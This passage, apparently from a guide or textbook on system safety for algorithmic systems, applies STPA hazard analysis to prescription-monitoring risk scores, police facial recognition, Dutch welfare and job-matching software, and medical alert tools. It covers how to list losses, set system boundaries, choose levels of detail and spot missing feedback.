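Surveillance can cause a public loss even when the software makes no mistakes. The team cites an estimate that half of all American adults were in police facial recognition systems by 2016. One FBI division received almost 9,000 search requests a month between December 2017 and April 2019. Most people in such a database will probably never learn of a search that affected them, so they would have nothing to tell an analyst who interviewed them. But if some of them stay away from a demonstration because they think the police could identify them, that is a loss to public life. The team's entry covers this case because it includes the mere perception of a surveillance state.

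The PDMP study came first and has no such split. Its five categories include disparities between groups but no loss to the public at large. The researchers list a patient giving up on the medical system as a hazard and elsewhere mention effects on trust in that system, but they don't list loss of trust as a separate loss. An analyst repeating the study could add it. If people with chronic pain stop telling doctors about it, clinicians will know less about their patients, including those who have never been refused treatment.

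### A list of harms to check against

Analysts can look for such gaps by comparing their list with one that somebody else has made. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five types with 20 sub-types. The PDMP team started from this taxonomy, which is where its three kinds of disparity come from. Each type suggests questions about the score:

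| Type of harm | What it covers | Questions about a PDMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Unjust beliefs about social groups, such as stereotypes | Do staff come to see disabled people as drug-seekers? |
| Allocative | Opportunities or money that a group doesn't get | Who receives less treatment? Could an employer use the score? |
| Quality of service | Worse performance for some groups, which costs them effort or benefits | Who has to try several pharmacies or answer more questions? |
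| Interpersonal | Loss of control, violence through technology, poorer health, lost privacy | Can patients see and dispute their scores? Who else could learn about their prescriptions? |
| Societal | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Do people stop telling doctors about their pain? |

This comparison works best after the analysts have named the stakeholders. Shelby and colleagues define allocative harms as falling on historically marginalised groups, so a prescribing doctor losing their licence doesn't really fit there or anywhere else in the taxonomy. An analyst who began with its five types of harm could miss the doctor's losses, and so miss a main reason for refusals.

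To build the taxonomy, the researchers also merged 66 codes for interpersonal harms into four sub-types, and 68 codes for societal harms into five. They warn that such a list can limit its users' imagination, and that their sources were mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook, with little from community campaigns. A sub-type such as "diminished health and well-being" is therefore only a starting point, and the analyst still has to find out whose health might suffer and how.

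### Three kinds of loss in three systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives more detailed instructions for making the list. Its method, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), adapts STPA to machine learning and sorts losses into three categories. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones of life, property and the environment. Performance-related losses arise when a system works less well than people expect, or when someone loses money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses are the remaining social harms, and the guide refers analysts to Shelby and colleagues' five types for these. A finished list usually has four to six losses and should never have more than ten.

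The researchers developed PHASE on three systems. The first, a Dutch hospital's model, warns doctors of sepsis in preterm infants before they would otherwise suspect it. The second, under development in Canada, uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a person approving each dose. In the third, artists who draw storyboards for videos use text-to-image models.

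| System | Safety-critical | Performance-related | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Infant's life or health | Time; physician's reputation | Patient's privacy |
| Insulin dosing | Patient's life or health | Efficiency; money | Quality of life |
| Storyboarding | None | Efficiency; quality; reputation | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

An analyst who considered only injury would have listed no losses for the storyboarding case. The categories are less useful for showing who loses. For the insulin system, Rismani and colleagues identified ten kinds of stakeholder. They noted that the patient's main carer worries about the patient and wants to protect their own mental health, but the final list of losses includes neither concern. "Loss of money" is not assigned to anyone, although the patient wants to spend less on care and the physician wants to earn more. In the storyboarding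 case, "reputation" covers both the artists and the company that makes the model. The guide's teaching example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The list of losses for COMPAS names the company, which could lose its reputation, and the judge, who could lose credibility, but it includes the defendant only by implication, under "loss of justice" and "loss of privacy".

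In the insulin case, the researchers linked every hazard to all four losses, which is another sign that a list of losses is too general. The links may well be accurate, since a wrong dose can harm a patient's health, cause discomfort, and waste time and money. But they do not help anyone decide which hazard to deal with first. Splitting "money" into the patient's costs and the physician's income would probably have shown some differences between the hazards.

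The three cases also differed in who supplied the information. For the sepsis alert, the lead researcher met a developer and a data scientist and relied mainly on a published article. For the insulin system, the researcher worked with two specialists in reinforcement learning, one of whom knew the clinical setting well. Neither account mentions interviews with patients or parents. The infants' parents are on the list of stakeholders, but none of the losses is specifically theirs. For the storyboards, the researcher held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people, including artists, and the list includes losses that artists care about, such as loss of creativity. The systems are too different for a fair comparison, but this pattern fits the common-sense view that people are best at naming their own losses.

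### Who takes part

The PDMP study had a similar limitation. Jatho and colleagues refer to "stakeholder-defined" losses, but their team of five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert included no patient, prescriber or pharmacist. They acknowledge that the results depend more on who is on the team than they would in a conventional safety analysis, and they credit the sociologist with improving both case studies.

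de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried bringing in outsiders. They studied Avola, a tool that Dutch caseworkers use to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people wrote from the law, so it is not a machine learning system, but the caseworker's position is much like that of a clinician with a risk score. The city, which the researchers don't name, describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms.

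The eight participants were four municipal officials, two staff from the municipal ombudsman's office, who help citizens in disputes with the city, and one person from each of two civil society organisations. Two of the officials only gave interviews. The other six participants attended three-hour workshops, one for officials and one for outsiders. Each received a large printed map of the system, which the researchers had drawn mostly from the register, and spent 40 minutes marking what was missing before comparing notes with the others. The researchers then combined the six maps into one.

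The officials added the politicians. Aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register, and they answer to the city council. The civil society staff added routes for complaints that the register omitted, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had done the city's risk assessments, and whether they still applied to the current version of the software.

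The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map, naming some youth support organisations and counsellors a citizen could turn to. They objected to the exercise itself. One said that their work was "more about the human interest", while the map was about systems. The other pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

The losses the researchers published suggest that the ombudsman's staff had a point. The researchers wrote these themselves, since the participants had worked only on the map, and no citizen who had applied for benefits took part. The published excerpt from their analysis includes three losses: denial of eligibility for benefits, deterioration in the system's performance, and inability to contest a decision. The first should specify wrongful denial, because some applicants don't qualify. The second describes the state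 of the software rather than a loss to a person. None of them covers what happens to a family that can't pay the rent. The ombudsman's staff hear about such things from the people involved, so they might have contributed most to listing the losses, which they were not asked to do.

From these losses, de Troya and colleagues developed four scenarios, which can follow one another in a single case:

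- **The caseworker.** A citizen's data are out of date, a possibility that one of the ombudsman's staff had raised, and Avola wrongly recommends refusal. The caseworker has the final say but trusts software that seems merely to apply the law, and the citizen loses the benefit.
- **The complaint.** The citizen complains, and the complaint goes back to the caseworker who handled the case. If nobody looks at all the complaints together, nobody notices that the same error keeps recurring, and the developer never receives a request to correct it.
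- **The ombudsman.** The citizen asks the ombudsman for help. The ombudsman wants to know how the law became software, but the city's assessment mentions "legal tests" without describing them, so the citizen gets no proper answer.
- **The court.** A civil society organisation considers suing and needs evidence of errors. The assessment gives no error rate. It says that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

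The second scenario shows how a diffuse loss can stay hidden even when every citizen complains. However, all four scenarios are only possibilities, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. They conclude that the participants revealed hazards that the register alone would not have shown. That is plausible, but the researchers had also interviewed officials and read the unpublished assessment, which the last three scenarios partly depend on. They did not repeat the analysis without the participants, so it is unclear how much the workshops added.

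Ombudsmen and campaigners are a practical choice for this work because they know many cases and understand the procedures, but they still speak on behalf of other people. For the PDMP score, an analyst could invite a patients' organisation and a pharmacist to help list the losses, then show the finished table to patients whom doctors had refused and ask what is missing.

### When one group's loss is another's gain

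The more people take part, the more likely they are to disagree about what counts as a loss. The PDMP team listed more scrutiny from law enforcement as a loss, but for police and licensing boards, that scrutiny is one reason to have the database. Similarly, a refused prescription is a loss for the patient but may protect the doctor from an investigation.

Merging losses into a single entry can hide these conflicts. In the facial recognition study, "loss of justice" includes both wrongful convictions and failures to convict. Police who accept weaker matches will probably catch more offenders but also arrest more innocent people, so this change could reduce failures to convict while increasing wrongful convictions. In the storyboarding list, two separate entries conflict. A strict filter on prompts and images protects the company's reputation, but it can also block legitimate work and so reduce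 the artists' creativity.

The simplest way to handle a conflict is to list the two losses separately, noting who bears each one and who gains from it. Subtracting one from the other at this stage would require the analysts to decide how much untreated pain a doctor's licence is worth before they knew whether a design could avoid both losses.

Some losses don't deserve protection. A person who sells diverted pills loses income when diversion falls, and so is a stakeholder on a literal reading. Rismani and colleagues accept that not every loss of something people value is a problem, but they give no firm rule for which to leave out. An analyst should record each exclusion and the reason for it, so that others can challenge it. Few people would object to leaving out the dealer's income, but it would be much more contentious to leave out police scrutiny on the grounds that honest patients have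 nothing to fear from it. A group of officials and the vendor might leave it out without noticing that they had made a choice.

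## Choosing the boundary and the level of detail

Once a team has agreed on the losses, it has to describe the states of the system that lead to them, and its members will often describe different things. One says that counting prescribers pushes up the scores of people who have had several operations. Another describes a woman in severe pain whom a nurse practitioner turned away. A third points out that the state has cut prescriptions for years without reducing deaths. All three can be right, because they are describing the same system at different levels of detail. Arguing about which of them has found the real hazard stalls the analysis, but writing down all three to avoid the argument produces a list whose entries can't be compared.

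### A mixed list, sorted

Jatho and colleagues did not stall, but their list of hazards for the PDMP score is a mixed one. It has 11 entries, and each leads to between two and five of the five categories of loss. In this table, the first two columns come from the study, and the last two sort the entries by the usual STPA definitions:

| Entry | Categories of loss | What it describes | Where it belongs |
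|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic or biased data | 2 | A cause inside one component | Loss scenarios |
| Inappropriately high score | 4 | An error about one patient | Loss scenarios |
| Inappropriately low score | 2 | An error about one patient | Loss scenarios |
| Excessive false positives | 4 | The high-score error, counted over a population | Loss scenarios |
| Excessive false negatives | 2 | The low-score error, counted over a population | Loss scenarios |
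| Over-prescribing | 2 | Something a prescriber does | Unsafe control actions |
| Under-prescribing | 3 | Something a prescriber does | Unsafe control actions |
| Abandonment | 4 | Something a prescriber does | Unsafe control actions |
| Most effective treatment not provided | 4 | The state of a patient's care | Hazards |
| Score leaked | 5 | Private information in the wrong hands | Hazards |
| Patient gives up on the medical system | 3 | A patient's response to earlier treatment | Loss scenarios |

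The second column shows the problem with mixing levels. It links biased data to two categories of loss and an inappropriately high score to four. But biased data does much of its damage by producing wrong scores, so it should lead to at least the same four. A manager who ranked the entries by number of losses would put the high score near the top and biased data near the bottom, even though they may be the same problem. The list also omits the study's most important finding, the mismatch between the score's target and the state's goal, although the team reports that it used STPA to identify this as a possible hazard almost immediately.

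Sorting the list doesn't delete anything. Most entries move to later steps of the analysis, and three broad hazards remain:

1. A patient who needs a controlled drug has nobody willing to provide it.
2. A patient is taking a controlled drug that is more likely to harm than to help.
3. Someone with no right to see a patient's prescriptions or scores has them.

The woman in severe pain is a case of the first hazard, and the count of prescribers is one possible cause of it. The failing policy doesn't need a separate hazard, because it consists of the first two occurring across the state while officials watch the number of prescriptions, which doesn't measure either.

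### Asking why and asking how

The engineers Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed a way to tell such levels apart, called the abstraction hierarchy. It describes a system at several levels, from its purpose at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. An analyst can take any level as the description of what the system does. The level above explains why, and the level below explains how. According to *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025), Leveson built her account of safety on this hierarchy. De Troya also led the Avola study.

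The original hierarchy has five levels, but four are enough for a PDMP score:

| Level | The PDMP score at this level |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Fewer people die of overdoses or become addicted, and people in pain still get treatment |
| Function | Clinicians and pharmacists provide controlled drugs to the patients they will help and withhold them from those they will harm |
| Process | Software ranks a patient's record against others in the state and displays a number |
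| Parts | Pharmacy records, the count of prescribers, the weights in the formula |

Suppose an analyst starts with the count of prescribers and asks what it is for, then asks why after each answer. The software counts prescribers to rank the patient's record, the ranking is supposed to help clinicians tell whom a drug will harm, and better decisions should mean fewer deaths. The analyst can check each of these claims. The second is weak, because a patient with many prescribers may simply have had many operations. Asking why is therefore also a way to find a proxy that doesn't serve its goal.

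The ranking is on a lower level than the clinician's decision because it is a means of making that decision, not because it happens first. These levels also differ from the layers of a control diagram, where height stands for authority. A control diagram places a licensing board above the prescribers it oversees, but the board isn't a more abstract description of them.

People usually know one level much better than the others. De Troya and colleagues give the example of a data scientist and a caseworker at the same employment service, who see different parts of it and form different pictures of how it works. When two such people disagree about a hazard, it helps to ask one why their problem matters and the other how theirs comes about. For example, someone who is worried about the count of prescribers will soon be talking about refused patients when asked why the count matters. Ask how the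 refusals come about, and a person worried about them may point to the count, or to a doctor who is afraid of losing a licence.

### Rules for adding detail

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few broad hazards, usually no more than seven to ten. A short list is easier to review and check for gaps, and a team can write one before settling the details of the design. Jatho and colleagues listed 21 hazards for police facial recognition, from wrongful warrants to mislabelled photographs, and most readers would not notice a gap in a list that long.

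Hazards shouldn't name causes, for the same reason that losses shouldn't. A quick test is to restate the hazard as a requirement. The first hazard above becomes "every patient who needs a controlled drug has somebody willing to provide it", which gives clinics, pharmacies and the state something to work towards. If the hazard were "biased data", the requirement would be "the data must be unbiased", which a program could meet and still leave Elizabeth Amirault in pain. Leveson and Thomas add a second kind of requirement, that somebody must detect the hazard and limit the loss if prevention fails. Here, somebody would have to notice that a patient has lost their prescriber and arrange care before withdrawal begins. Neither requirement specifies a solution, because choosing one this early can lead analysts to overlook better ones.

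The same test rules out hazards that are defined too broadly. An aircraft in flight can crash, but flight is not a hazard, because preventing it would defeat the purpose of having aircraft. "A patient takes an opioid" is not a hazard for the same reason.

Splitting a hazard into sub-hazards is useful when it helps a team work out how to control the hazard. Jatho and colleagues found it easy to generate long lists and had to keep reminding themselves to add only as much detail as they needed to reason about control. Leveson and Thomas split a hazard by asking what someone would have to control to prevent it. For an aircraft that comes too close to other objects on the ground, the answers are deceleration, acceleration and steering, which they break down into ten sub-hazards, such as too little deceleration on landing. Engineers can then write a requirement specifically for the brakes. Splitting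 the same hazard by type of passenger would make the list longer without helping anyone prevent a collision. Similarly, splitting the first PDMP hazard by diagnosis is useful only if somebody can do something different for each diagnosis, such as exempting cancer patients from a prescribing limit.

Thomas (2024) gives a stricter rule for loss scenarios in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, advising analysts to write a few broad scenarios, look for solutions, and add detail only if they find none. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) applies this approach to the Mars Polar Lander, starting from the broad scenario that the lander is in the air but its touchdown signal doesn't indicate this. One possible remedy is to check a second instrument, such as the radar altimeter. That could protect the lander whether the false signal came from the unfolding legs, the parachute or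 something nobody had considered. An analyst who started with the legs might only have made the software ignore the sensors while the legs unfolded.

The rule works better as a default than as a strict condition. In the lander example, Thomas still writes detailed scenarios after finding broad remedies. A broad remedy can also turn out to be too expensive or create new hazards. Thomas also limits how far one scenario should go. An analyst explaining a controller's bad decision stops at the information that led to it, and explains in a separate scenario why that information was wrong. For a refused patient, the first scenario would end with the clinician seeing a high score, and the second would cover how the software produced it.

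Thomas reports that this procedure found overlooked scenarios in every application, including aircraft, nuclear plants and software at Google. This is encouraging, but Thomas developed and teaches the procedure. Thomas acknowledges that it takes longer to learn and that it's unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. For a light analysis, Thomas suggests asking experts on the system why a controller might act as the scenario describes. On one project, the experts gave useful answers in under 15 minutes.

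An analysis that stays broad can also miss problems. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes a method that examines a model's development separately, because an analysis of the whole system can't identify some of the errors people make there, such as mislabelling training data. At the system level, the model just looks inaccurate. In the PDMP case, thinking about clinics would never have revealed that vets' prescriptions go under the owner's name. Finding that out took someone who knew the records. To catch such problems and still keep its list of hazards short, a team should ask people who know each component what could go wrong there, and file the answers as scenarios under the broad hazards.

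### Diagrams that agree with each other

Control diagrams raise the same problem, because a team usually draws a simple one first and then adds detail. In *Modelling Multiple Levels of Abstraction in Hierarchical Control Structures*, Rejzek, Björnsdóttir and Krauss (2017) observed that analysts typically discard the simple diagram as they do this. They propose keeping one model of the system and drawing several diagrams from it, as a transport authority might publish several maps of one network.

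The diagrams then have to agree. Rejzek and colleagues worked out 22 rules and checks for diagrams at different levels, and another 12 for diagrams that show different aspects of a system, such as its development and its operation. Every controller, control action and piece of feedback must appear on at least one diagram. Analysts must examine every control action for hazards, whichever diagram it is on. If one piece of feedback has several recipients, one recipient must include the others. For example, an arrow to "the clinic" on the simple diagram can go to a particular person in the clinic on the detailed one.

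This last rule can expose a real fault. Suppose the simple diagram shows a clinic that receives a patient's score and the patient's own account of the pain, then decides on treatment. The detailed diagram splits the clinic into a receptionist, who sees the score when a new patient calls, and a doctor, who would hear about the pain at the appointment. If the receptionist can turn the patient away, the person who makes the decision never hears about the pain. Each diagram looks sensible on its own, and an analyst finds the gap only by tracing every arrow from one to the other.

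Rejzek and colleagues warn that people who work on separate diagrams can lose sight of the whole, and expect that keeping the diagrams consistent will require software. A small team working by hand should probably limit itself to two levels.

### One hazard at three levels

The first PDMP hazard shows how these rules work together. The remedies in this table are illustrations, and nobody has tested them:

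| Level | Hazard or scenario | Possible remedy | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole service | A patient who needs a controlled drug has nobody willing to provide it | A clinic that must accept patients whom others have refused | The state |
| Clinics and pharmacies | A clinic turns away a new patient before anyone examines them | No refusal without an examination | Clinic managers |
| | A prescriber stops a patient's drug and nobody takes over | A handover before treatment stops | Licensing board |
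| | No pharmacy within reach will fill a valid prescription | A call to the prescriber before any refusal | Pharmacy chains |
| The score | Three surgeons at one hospital count as three prescribers, and a clinician reads the high score as drug-seeking | Counting one hospital's surgeons once | The vendor |

A clinic of last resort would help refused patients whatever the reason for the refusal, even if it had nothing to do with the score. If the clinic had enough places and everyone could reach it, the team could stop the analysis there. But if the state can afford only one such clinic, in the capital, refused patients elsewhere would still have nobody to treat them, and the team would need a more detailed analysis.

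Three sub-hazards make sense because different people control admission, continuing treatment and dispensing. The handover rule probably needs no further detail, since it protects patients whether their doctor retires or is worried about scores. The examination rule is weaker because a clinician can examine a patient, misread the score and refuse anyway, which is why the team should analyse the score itself. The team has no reason to study the formula's individual weights unless changing them would solve a problem that the other remedies don't.

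If the team had started with the score, it might have corrected the count of prescribers and considered the work finished. Doctors who feared for their licences could still have refused patients on high doses. Fixing a problem at a low level therefore doesn't by itself remove the broader hazard. The team has to return to the higher level and check which patients still can't find a doctor.

### Drawing the boundary where someone has control

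The highest level in that table depended on treating the state as part of the system. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control, since they can set requirements only for those. But a PDMP score has no single group of designers. The vendor controls the formula and the display, the state decides who may see the data, and each clinic decides whom it admits. Widening the boundary brings different problems into view:

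| Boundary around | Problems an analyst can find | Still outside |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Errors on test data; differences in error rates between groups | Where the records come from; what people do with the score |
| Also the data and development | A dog's prescriptions on its owner's record; a poor proxy as the target | Clinicians' reactions |
| Also its use in clinics and pharmacies | Refusals by prescribers protecting themselves; six pharmacies relying on one score | The investigations that prescribers fear |
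| Also the state's oversight | Officials who judge the program by the number of prescriptions | The street supply of fentanyl |

If the team draws the boundary around the model alone, a doctor's refusal becomes part of the environment, which the team treats as fixed. The team can still record the harm, but it can set requirements only for the developers. The only remedy left is a more accurate model, which does little for a patient whose doctor fears an investigation.

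PHASE avoids this by placing data, development and use inside the boundary. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023) similarly examined text-to-image models at three stages: processing the data, combining the model with other models, and use. For facial recognition, Jatho and colleagues put the algorithm at the bottom of the diagram under two sets of controllers, one for development and one for operation. An analyst can then trace a developer's decision to its effects in use. If the developers never define what success means socially, one result is that nobody weighs false matches against missed ones or, described more broadly, that a warrant is issued for the wrong person.

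A team can draw a wide boundary without analysing everything inside it. Jatho and colleagues drew seven main control loops for the PDMP score and analysed the two they thought had the greatest impact, patient care and decisions about data. They left the other five on the diagram, where readers can see them and ask about them. They also advise modelling losses that occur beyond the boundary, since this may reveal a new requirement or a reason to move the boundary. For example, a patient's purchase of a fentanyl pill on the street happens outside the boundary, but a handover inside it might have kept the patient from looking for one.

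People can also choose a boundary that serves their own interests, knowingly or not. De Troya and colleagues argue that those with the power to describe a system impose their own priorities on it, sometimes without realising. Bamboo Health holds that the prescribing decision remains with the provider, which puts that decision outside the boundary of its product. It may be right about who decides, but a company that analysed only its product would never have to explain a refusal to prescribe.

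### Checking what was left out

Every boundary and every level of detail leaves something out, usually for good reason. De Troya and colleagues use the term misabstraction for a simplified description that omits important context and causes problems once people use the design. Their example is a decision tool that comes between a caseworker and a jobseeker who used to talk face to face. Those conversations also helped the caseworker understand the jobseeker's circumstances. If the designers overlook this, the tool can work as planned and still leave the caseworker less able to help.

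Selbst, boyd and colleagues described five mistakes of this kind in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They were writing about attempts to make machine learning fair, and called the mistakes traps. All five have counterparts in PDMP scoring:

| Trap | The mistake | An example with a PDMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system in which the social goal has to hold | Testing the model's accuracy but not what clinicians do with the score |
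| Portability | Reusing a solution where conditions differ | Applying a model trained on deaths from 2013 to 2016 after illicit opioids had spread |
| Formalism | Treating a social idea as if a formula captured all of it | Calling a refusal fair because groups have equal error rates, though the patient got no reason and no appeal |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a technology changes the behaviour around it | Assuming that doctors will keep accepting patients whose scores make the doctors look bad |
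| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer is technical | Improving the score when more places in addiction treatment would save more lives |

The solutionism trap is the hardest for a development team to notice, because a team hired to build a score will rarely conclude that the state should spend the money on something else. The five traps make good questions to ask before an analysis ends, but they don't tell the analyst where in the system to look. De Troya and colleagues make the search more systematic by dividing the system into four frames:

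| Frame | What it includes | In PDMP scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Model, data, software, hardware and measures of performance | The formula and its error rates |
| Operational | The people who use and oversee the software, and what they can see and do | A pharmacist deciding whether to fill a prescription |
| Organisational | Management, design work, contracts, training and complaints | A hospital's policy on high scores |
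| Institutional | Laws, standards and informal norms | Licensing rules; the belief that careful doctors prescribe few opioids |

A frame is a region of the system, and an analyst can describe any frame broadly or in detail. For the institutional frame, "the law regulates prescribing" is a broad description, and the wording of one clause is a detailed one. Frames therefore don't replace levels of abstraction, and a team needs to check both.

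### Four gaps in a Dutch tender

De Troya and colleagues tested their approach on a system that nobody had built yet. The Dutch public employment service, UWV, had published a tender for software that would match jobseekers with vacancies using a standard classification of skills. The researchers analysed the six of the tender's 17 documents that set out the system's requirements. A tender suits this purpose because it contains what suppliers need to know about the setting where people will use their software, so anything missing from it may also be missing from the design.

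In their method, the analyst names five things: the frame, the omitted contextual factor, the resulting mismatch between what the designers know and what the users need, the limitation this causes in use, and the consequence. In the algorithmic frame, the missing factor was a standard of performance. According to the tender, standardised data would improve the quality of the matches, but the tender included no measure of quality and no minimum. It also didn't require the supplier to compare results between groups of jobseekers. A supplier could therefore meet every requirement with a system that gave poor recommendations, whether in general or mainly to some groups. The jobseekers affected could miss suitable jobs without learning why.

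The researchers found one gap in each frame:

| Frame | Left out | Mismatch | Limitation in use | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A standard of performance | The supplier doesn't know what quality UWV expects | Poor or uneven matches can pass as acceptable | Some groups lose opportunities |
| Operational | Caseworkers' need to understand a match | The supplier doesn't know what information they need | Caseworkers can't give useful feedback on bad matches | Discriminatory patterns go unnoticed |
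| Organisational | A way for jobseekers to complain about the system | Existing complaints staff may know little about the software | Jobseekers struggle to explain what went wrong, or give up | Harms get no adequate response |
| Institutional | Anti-discrimination law | The supplier receives no explicit duty to check for bias | UWV has no plan for discrimination by the software | Discrimination continues without correction |

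These gaps reinforce each other. Without a duty to check for bias, the supplier has less reason to measure performance by group. Caseworkers might notice a pattern, but they can't see why the software made a match. Jobseekers have no clear way to complain. The developers may then take the lack of feedback as evidence that the system works well. De Troya and colleagues call following a gap from frame to frame a "sociotechnical stack trace", after the list programmers use to find where an error began.

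The findings do not amount to a list of faults, because no system was in operation and nobody had been harmed. UWV may already have a complaints procedure, as the researchers acknowledge, and Dutch anti-discrimination law applies whether or not a tender mentions it. Later talks with the supplier could have filled the other gaps. But the tender covered privacy and security in detail, including how to report a data breach, so the omission of discrimination probably reflects what its writers were used to thinking about rather than a general lack of detail.

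People using the recipe also can't find a gap that none of them would recognise. De Troya and colleagues noticed that the tender didn't mention discrimination because they knew from other research that hiring software can discriminate. They accept that the method won't necessarily find everything that matters. One way to find more gaps is to have someone who works in each frame look for what is missing, as the outsiders did when they added complaint routes to the map of Avola.

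Applying the recipe to the PDMP score reveals an omission that an accuracy test can't detect. In the institutional frame, a designer who assumes that clinicians consult the score only for information has left out the threat to their licences. Warning clinicians not to refuse medication because of the score alone doesn't remove that threat.

### Knowing when to stop

An analyst who tries to account for all the relevant context may never finish. De Troya and colleagues agree with the computer scientist Paul Dourish that people keep renegotiating what is relevant, so context is not a fixed set of facts. If so, no description can be complete, and after any harm a critic can find some context that the designers left out. Misabstraction would then explain every failure, so the concept wouldn't help designers prevent them.

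The definition helps set the level of detail because it covers only omissions that matter in use. But people often learn which omissions mattered only after the harm has occurred. De Troya and colleagues leave how much detail is enough to future research, so a team has to set its own limit.

Jatho's rule for splitting hazards suggests a test for which context to include. A team can add a piece of context only if it would change a loss, a hazard, the choice of who should act or the remedy. How patients pay for prescriptions passes this test if it affects the score, because poor patients may then need protection that others don't. The brand of a clinic's record software usually fails, but it passes if one brand shows the score to receptionists, because the remedy might then be to change who sees the screen.

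The team can stop when two conditions hold. First, each broad hazard has a remedy that some named party can carry out, or the team has recorded that nobody inside the boundary can prevent it. Second, a person who knows each of the four frames has reviewed the analysis and suggested nothing that passes the test. The second condition guards against abuse of the rule, since a vendor working alone could easily decide that nothing outside its software would change a remedy. The decision to stop is still a judgement based on what people know today, and it doesn't prove that the analysis is complete.

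For this reason, the team should write down its main omissions and what would require adding each one back to the analysis. It might leave employers out of the PDMP analysis after confirming that none of them can see the scores. If the state later allowed hospitals to check the scores of applicants for jobs that involve dispensing drugs, an applicant could lose the job because of three operations, and the team would have to reconsider the third hazard.

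## Finding hazards when every part works as designed

Once the team has set the system's boundary, it can look for ways the system could reach a hazardous state. For a PDMP score, a component-by-component search such as FMEA would cover failures worth checking for, including a prescription on the wrong patient's record, a miscalculated rank, a screen that shows no score and a prescriber who overlooks one. But it would tend to miss a case where the prescriber reads a correct score correctly and then ends the patient's treatment, because nothing has failed.

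Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in coastal Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Ferries carry cars with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked as designed, so testing either one separately would have found nothing wrong.

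Medical software can have the same kind of gap. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to the software that sends alerts to clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In one scenario, a patient mentions a drug that another doctor prescribed, and the clinician types it into the notes as free text. The rules that warn of dangerous combinations may not pick up free text, so no alert appears when the clinician prescribes a second drug that reacts badly with the first. The scenario draws on interviews with experts and doesn't describe a known injury.

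An investigator could call the typed note a human error and send the clinician for training. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case, a flight simulator in Graz, Austria, whose pedals kept breaking even though the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator left out the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots braked harder and for longer than they needed to. The university could have blamed the pilots, trained them or bought stronger pedals without finding this cause. A search for broken parts would have found the pedals, and the university would have gone on replacing them.

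### The patient care loop

Missing feedback of this kind is easier to notice on a control diagram. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022), in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, the earlier version of the main study, described the loop around a PDMP score after a two-week sprint. The first three rows of this table follow their description, apart from the last column. The fourth row and the last column come from asking what each controller would need to know to do its job well:

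| Controller | What it constrains | Control action | Feedback it receives | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring software | The patient's treatment | An overall risk score, and separate scores for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants | Prescriptions; choice of doctors and pharmacies; method of payment | Whether the patient's pain improved |
| Monitoring program | The prescriber | Average score and dose of the prescriber's patients; warning letters; reports to police where state law requires them | Prescriptions; patients retained; doses compared with a general standard | Whether the doses suited those patients |
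| Monitoring program | The pharmacist | A duty to consider the score before filling a prescription | Prescriptions filled; required steps completed | Valid prescriptions refused |
| Prescriber | The patient's treatment | Prescribing, tapering or refusing | The patient's account; the score; later visits | What became of a patient after a refusal |

The team left its uncertainties in the description. Its list of data that feed the score ends with a question mark, and in the entry for pharmacists the team asks how anyone audits them. Some of the listed data are also in dispute. Jatho and colleagues include diagnoses and arrest history, and *Dosing Discrimination* reports that Bamboo Health concedes using health records, court records and histories of sexual trauma. The company's overview lists only PDMP data as inputs to the Overdose Risk Score. These accounts may refer to different dates or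 products. An analyst should draw the arrow from arrest history to the score and mark it as disputed, because if arrests do raise a score, police decisions affect medical care without anyone intending it.

The most serious gap is in the last row. Leveson and Thomas call a controller's beliefs about what it controls its process model. A prescriber who refuses a patient and hears nothing more can keep believing that the refusal did no harm, much as the pilots kept pressing the pedals.

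The monitoring program may even record the refusal as an improvement. Suppose a doctor has 19 patients who score 200 and one who scores 700, for an average of 225. If the doctor drops the patient who scores 700, the average falls to 200, and the program's figures don't show what happened to that patient.

Feedback can also mislead when it does arrive. *FairSense* (2025) models the loop between a patient's score and later visits to doctors. It assumes that patients with higher scores need more visits, and varies how strongly visits and prescriptions respond to the score. The data on those visits would be accurate, but the software would treat the visits as a sign of risk even though its own earlier score had helped cause them. Because the model assumes this response, it doesn't show how large the effect is among real patients.

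Adding a source of data doesn't close a gap unless it is somebody's job to use it. The VA has data on how often clinicians override alerts, but Thomas and colleagues found that no group was responsible for monitoring them. Three or four people manage thousands of alert rules. They learn that a rule is broken mainly when a clinician chooses to report it, and the detailed logs disappear after 30 days. A control diagram should therefore name the person who reads each piece of feedback and can act on it.

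### Four questions about one score

With the loop drawn, the analysts take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. Jatho and colleagues did this for the action "provide risk score" and linked each answer to their list of hazards:

| Question | Hazards the team listed |
|---|---|
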